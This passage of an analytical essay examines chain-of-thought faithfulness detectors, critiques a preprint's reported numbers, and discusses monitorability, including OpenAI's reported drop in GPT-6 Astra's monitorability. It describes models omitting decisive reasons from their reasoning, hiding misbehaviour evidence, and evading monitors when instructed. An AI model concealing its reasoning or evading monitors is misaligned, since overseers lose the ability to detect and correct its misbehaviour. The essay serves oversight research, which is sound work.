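The edit-based detector did best on familiar data, but its average performance fell the most on unfamiliar data. The attention-based detector fell to about chance in Turkish, so a company that had validated it in English would believe it was screening Turkish traces effectively when its results were close to random.

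Mohammad and colleagues report that every existing detector lost at least 0.15. They use the loss in the worst of the three settings for most detectors, but the average loss for the attention-based one. Averaged across the settings, the third and fourth detectors in the table lose only about 0.12 and 0.13.

The researchers also checked how often a detector changed its verdict when they altered a trace in a way that should not affect its label, such as paraphrasing it. They then retrained each detector with different random seeds to measure how much of this instability came from chance. Chance accounted for 82% of the instability in the attention-based detector but only 27% to 30% in the other five, so most of their changed verdicts came from the altered traces. The abstract's claim that random sampling causes over 80% of the instability is therefore true of only one detector, and the randomness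 comes from retraining the detector, not from sampling new traces.

One recommendation is to average the scores of three or four retrained copies. For the attention-based detector, averaging four copies reduced the rate of changed verdicts only from 28% to 24%, which is surprisingly little if retraining caused most of the changes. Averaging also can't correct a systematic error, so it would make an inverted detector's wrong verdicts more consistent, which could make the detector look more reliable.

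As another safeguard, SIFT gives no verdict when it is uncertain. It abstained on 51% of traces, and its guarantee for the rest allows up to a quarter of the verdicts to be wrong. The traces it skipped were longer and more often had wrong answers, so its error rate on the others is weak evidence of how it would perform on difficult cases. A user who sees a verdict marked "certified" might expect it to be much more reliable.

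The labels come from planted cues that decide the answer without appearing in the trace, combined with expert audits. The experts agreed well (kappa of about 0.80), but their agreement doesn't establish that a cue decided the answer in a particular case. To check whether altered traces kept the same mechanism, the researchers scrambled the reasoning and recorded whether the answer changed. This is an importance test, and the paper's own indistinguishability theorem shows that such a test can't determine how an answer arose.

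There are other reasons to treat the preprint's numbers with caution. Its main summary score is multiplied by the share of traces that receive a verdict, which limits SIFT's score to at most 0.49, but the reported score is 0.72. The preprint reports 750 base questions, but also four subjects with 250 questions each, which would total 1,000. It also cites Lanham and colleagues as finding that larger models are generally more faithful, when they found the opposite on most of their tasks. The direction of the transfer results is still believable, since Ivanova and colleagues' monitors also did much worse on unfamiliar questions, but the exact losses need an independent replication.

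### Which claims a score can support

A developer might write in a system card, the document published with a new model, that the model's chains of thought have become more faithful. Before accepting this, a reader needs to know which kind of failure the developer tested for, because a model could improve on one kind and get worse on another. Hint tests mainly check whether a trace misstates or omits what decided the answer. The original filler test mainly checks whether the model does useful computation while it writes, without putting the results into words. Paraphrasing mainly checks whether the choice of words carries information that an ordinary reader doesn't notice.

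Even a modest generalisation, such as that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, can depend on the test. Anthropic found that traces which omitted a hint were longer on average than those which mentioned it. But models trained to be brief might do worse on a test of how much hidden information a fixed amount of text can carry, because they might choose each word more carefully. There is no evidence that current models do this, but a result about omitted hints can't rule it out.

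Running every available test would help, but no trace can include everything, so someone would still have to decide which omissions matter. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, and leaving this out of the text harms nobody. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made a mistake in a trace and later corrected it without saying so. That omission is more serious because the written steps no longer lead to the answer. A single score that weighted both omissions equally would be hard to interpret.

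The safest claims describe the test itself. In the hint experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, for certain hints and questions and as judged by a particular classifier. This result doesn't show that 25% of its reasoning is faithful. Comparing two models also requires using the same prompts and classifier, since a different classifier can reverse the ranking.

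### Monitorability as an alternative target

A developer could avoid some of these difficulties by instead measuring monitorability, which is how reliably the trace reveals that a model is about to do something like cheat on a test or delete a file. A safety team that can catch such actions may not need an accurate account of every step. The labels are also easier to obtain, because the team can observe whether the model cheated, and harmless omissions, such as leaving out a planned rhyme, don't lower the score.

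The main objection is that a trace can predict an action while hiding the reason for it. Suppose a model choosing between two job candidates writes about their experience but picks the first because of gender, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done when choosing a nurse. A monitor that reads the trace can predict the choice almost perfectly, so monitorability for the decision is high. But the monitor can't tell that the decision was discriminatory, and it would wrongly predict the same choice if the candidates' genders were swapped.

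Researchers could respond by asking the monitor to detect the reason for the choice, in this case whether gender affected it. To know when it did, they could swap the genders and ask the model again, but hint tests use the same kind of evidence, and it leaves the same uncertainty about any single trace. Monitorability therefore makes labelling easier mainly for behaviour that someone can observe directly.

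A monitorability score can also give false reassurance if it has no baseline. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating when it reads both the trace and the model's actions, and 88% when it reads only the actions. A reader who sees only the 90% can't tell that the trace adds just two percentage points. The score also depends on the monitor, so a developer could report a higher score after switching to a better monitor, even if the traces were no easier to monitor.

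### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measured the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. At most output lengths, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Comparing the models at similar lengths matters because a longer output gives a monitor more text to examine.

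The LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes the card's explanation that the score fell because Astra's chain of thought contains less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior". The evaluation therefore measures whether the trace contains the evidence a monitor needs, not whether it is accurate, so the lower score doesn't show that Astra's traces are false.

The card gives results for non-adversarial conditions, in which testers do nothing to change the signals that the model gives its monitors, and for adversarial conditions, in which they directly encourage it to evade monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, and the evidence so far comes largely from evaluations in which testers told the model to do so. These tests measure what a model can do when instructed,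 so their failure rates don't estimate how often monitoring fails in ordinary use.

OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and takes this as a sign that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This is reassuring only to the extent that the evaluations could have detected such concealment.

OpenAI also reports that, across its alignment evaluations, Astra was less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. This improvement doesn't cancel out the loss of monitorability. Suppose, hypothetically, that an older model breaks a rule in 40 of 10,000 tasks and a monitor catches 90% of these cases, missing four. If a newer model breaks a rule in only 20 of 10,000 tasks but the monitor catches 60%, it misses eight. Undetected misbehaviour has doubled even though the model misbehaves half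 as often, so a reader needs both the misbehaviour rate and the monitor's detection rate, measured on comparable tasks.

Some readers may mistake a worse score for a better one. Forkast reports that a score called chain-of-thought controllability rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, and describes this as an improvement. If the score measures how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request, a higher value is a reason to trust the chain of thought less, because the model has more control over what a monitor sees.

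Comparing developers' scores would require the developers to agree on what to measure. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's looped Transformer design, in which a model applies the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would have to specify the tasks, the monitor and the baseline, because changing any of them can raise a score without making the traces more informative.
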